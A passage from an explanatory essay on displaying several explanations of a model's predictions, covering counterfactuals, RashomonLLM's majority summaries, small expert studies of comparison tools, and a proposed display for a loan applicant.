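They recommend combining local scores with a counterfactual, a statement of which changes to the input would alter the prediction. In their example, cholesterol has the largest score for a patient's risk of a heart attack, so the patient may think lowering it alone would be enough. The counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. A counterfactual would also show the loan applicant how much losing her good payment history would matter at each bank, which the banks' identical SHAP charts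 cannot show.

Three quantities are meant to guide the choice. $H(X)$ is the amount of understandable information in explanation $X$, $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that $X$ and $Y$ share, and the gain from adding $Y$ is

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y).$$

If a counterfactual contains five pieces of information and the chart already shows two of them, the gain is three. The symbols come from information theory, but the framework has no fixed way to calculate $H$. Xuan and colleagues suggest counting features or measuring length, among other options, so two designers could easily arrive at different values. The criteria also conflict. The gain is largest when the explanations share nothing, but Xuan and colleagues reject this case because readers could not connect the explanations. Without a fixed calculation or a threshold for how much overlap is enough, the framework works best as a checklist for now.

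### RashomonLLM merges its explanations

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) describes RashomonLLM, which produces explanations in words. One language-model agent writes rules from labelled examples, for instance that a high balance makes bank customers more likely to leave if they joined recently. Another agent predicts outcomes from those rules, and a third rewrites the rules after seeing the errors. Li repeats this loop with differently worded instructions and hides a random 20% of the features in each round, so that the runs produce different explanations.

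Users then receive a single summary. A further step splits every explanation into separate claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. The system is therefore designed to combine several explanations instead of displaying them for comparison.

A majority rule can hide disagreement between explanations, as Li's own figures show. In a simulation with 10,000 credit scores, SHAP ranked recent enquiries first and length of credit history second for all five types of model. It ranked credit utilisation above missed payments for three of them and below for two. A majority summary would keep the claim that utilisation matters more, which has 60% support, and omit the opposite ranking from the other two models. More could be lost in the loan data where payment history and savings always match. If half the explanations named only payment history and half only savings,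 neither claim would pass the threshold, and the summary might mention just the small loan.

Li calls an explanation "useful" if it supports accurate prediction, and leaves it to later research to test whether people find the explanations useful. The system's results on predicting customer losses, transplant survival and clicks are therefore not evidence that readers would find them useful.

### What experts said, and one controlled experiment

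Experts have tried or watched three of these systems:

| System | Experts | What they did | A difficulty they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOUNTAINEER | 3 | Followed a guided demonstration of the credit case | One mostly uses SHAP and saw limited use for comparisons |
| XALIGN | 3 | Interpreted the weather data while thinking aloud | The meteorologist found it hard to relate rules to scores |
| VAR | 5 | Chose models by their usual numerical methods, then with VAR | Overlapping dots |

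Most comments were favourable. One expert thought that reaching the same conclusions without MOUNTAINEER would take a lot of time and manual work. But the demonstration had led the experts to those conclusions, so it does not show that they would have found them on their own. The VAR study did include a comparison, but the experts always used VAR second, and the study reports their opinions without measuring their speed or the quality of their choices.

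All three participants in the XALIGN study agreed that XALIGN would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but nobody tested whether it did. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. None of these studies ran a controlled trial, which would assign people to different displays and count how often they accepted wrong predictions.

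There is better evidence about a different kind of explanation, the text shown with a language model's answer. In a 2026 experiment, each participant saw one type of explanation and could not check the answer. People became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when they saw reasoning traces, which a model writes before answering, or explanations written afterwards. Of the conditions tested, only showing arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

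An argument against an answer is a reason to think it false, whereas a second chart of scores is usually just another description of how the model reached the same prediction. The case for showing people opposing arguments therefore doesn't automatically extend to two conflicting charts. SHAP and LIME disagree about the loan applicant's payment history, but neither gives her a reason to doubt the model's prediction of 0.7. Negative scores don't give her one either, because they show what lowered the output, not whether it is wrong. A closer equivalent to an opposing argument would be to show a loan officer an equally good model that rejects the applicant, or an entry in the applicant's file that looks mistaken. Nobody has tested this with the same design.

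### A display for the loan applicant

A display of several explanations should show what they all share and separate the two reasons they differ. Suppose the bank uses the first loan model, and each SHAP run can use only two of the four background rows. The table shows the average over the six possible runs, with the range in brackets. LIME uses all eight on-off combinations, so its scores do not vary.

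| Question | Payment history | Savings | Small loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lifts her prediction above that of other people? (SHAP) | 0.20 (0.10–0.30) | 0.20 (0.10–0.30) | 0.15 (0.10–0.20) |
| What are the slopes of the best straight-line fit near her? (LIME) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| How far would the output fall if she lost this advantage? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A line above the table could state that each feature counts in her favour in every run and under every question. The SHAP row needs a note that the order is not settled, because payment history ranks above the small loan in three of the six runs, below it in one and level with it in two. A label between the rows should explain that their scores differ because they answer different questions.

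A button that adds data would show the distinction. With three background rows, the range for payment history narrows to 0.13–0.27, and with all four it disappears, but the gaps between the rows of the table would remain. Results from rival models belong on a separate page because they concern borrowers.

This design is untested. Applicants might still average the three rows, or take the largest number as the truth.

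### Objections to showing several explanations

Every added explanation takes time to read. With three explainers, three classes and all 32 features, XALIGN's weather example would fill 288 rows of coloured cells. Xuan and colleagues warn that complicated pairs of explanations could overload people, and in the wine experiment even simple margins slowed participants without improving their decisions. The loan display can reduce the burden by letting the applicant choose a question and showing only the row for that question at first. Many people will never open the other rows, which gives the designer a lot of influence, so the applicant should choose the question before any scores appear.

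A more serious worry is that having several explanations makes it easier to pick a convenient one, as the bank could do with its two equally accurate formulas. Woźnica and colleagues admit that their published results could help someone find the software that offers the most freedom to do this. A dashboard that only the bank can see may therefore make this problem worse. It would be safer for the bank to commit to a model and an explainer before looking at any scores, and to keep a record of every explanation it computes. An auditor could then check whether the reason the bank gave the applicant came from the agreed procedure.

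Giving methods equal space on a screen can also suggest that they are equally good. When XALIGN's three grids agree, a user may treat them as independent evidence, although two of them estimate the same Shapley values. A useless method can do more harm than a duplicate. In the loan display, the explainer that gives every applicant the same scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would seem to confirm that the small loan ranks last and to break the tie between the other two features. Designers should test each explainer before including it, for example on a simple model whose correct scores they can work out by hand. The explainer with fixed scores would fail once they changed the model, because its scores would stay the same.
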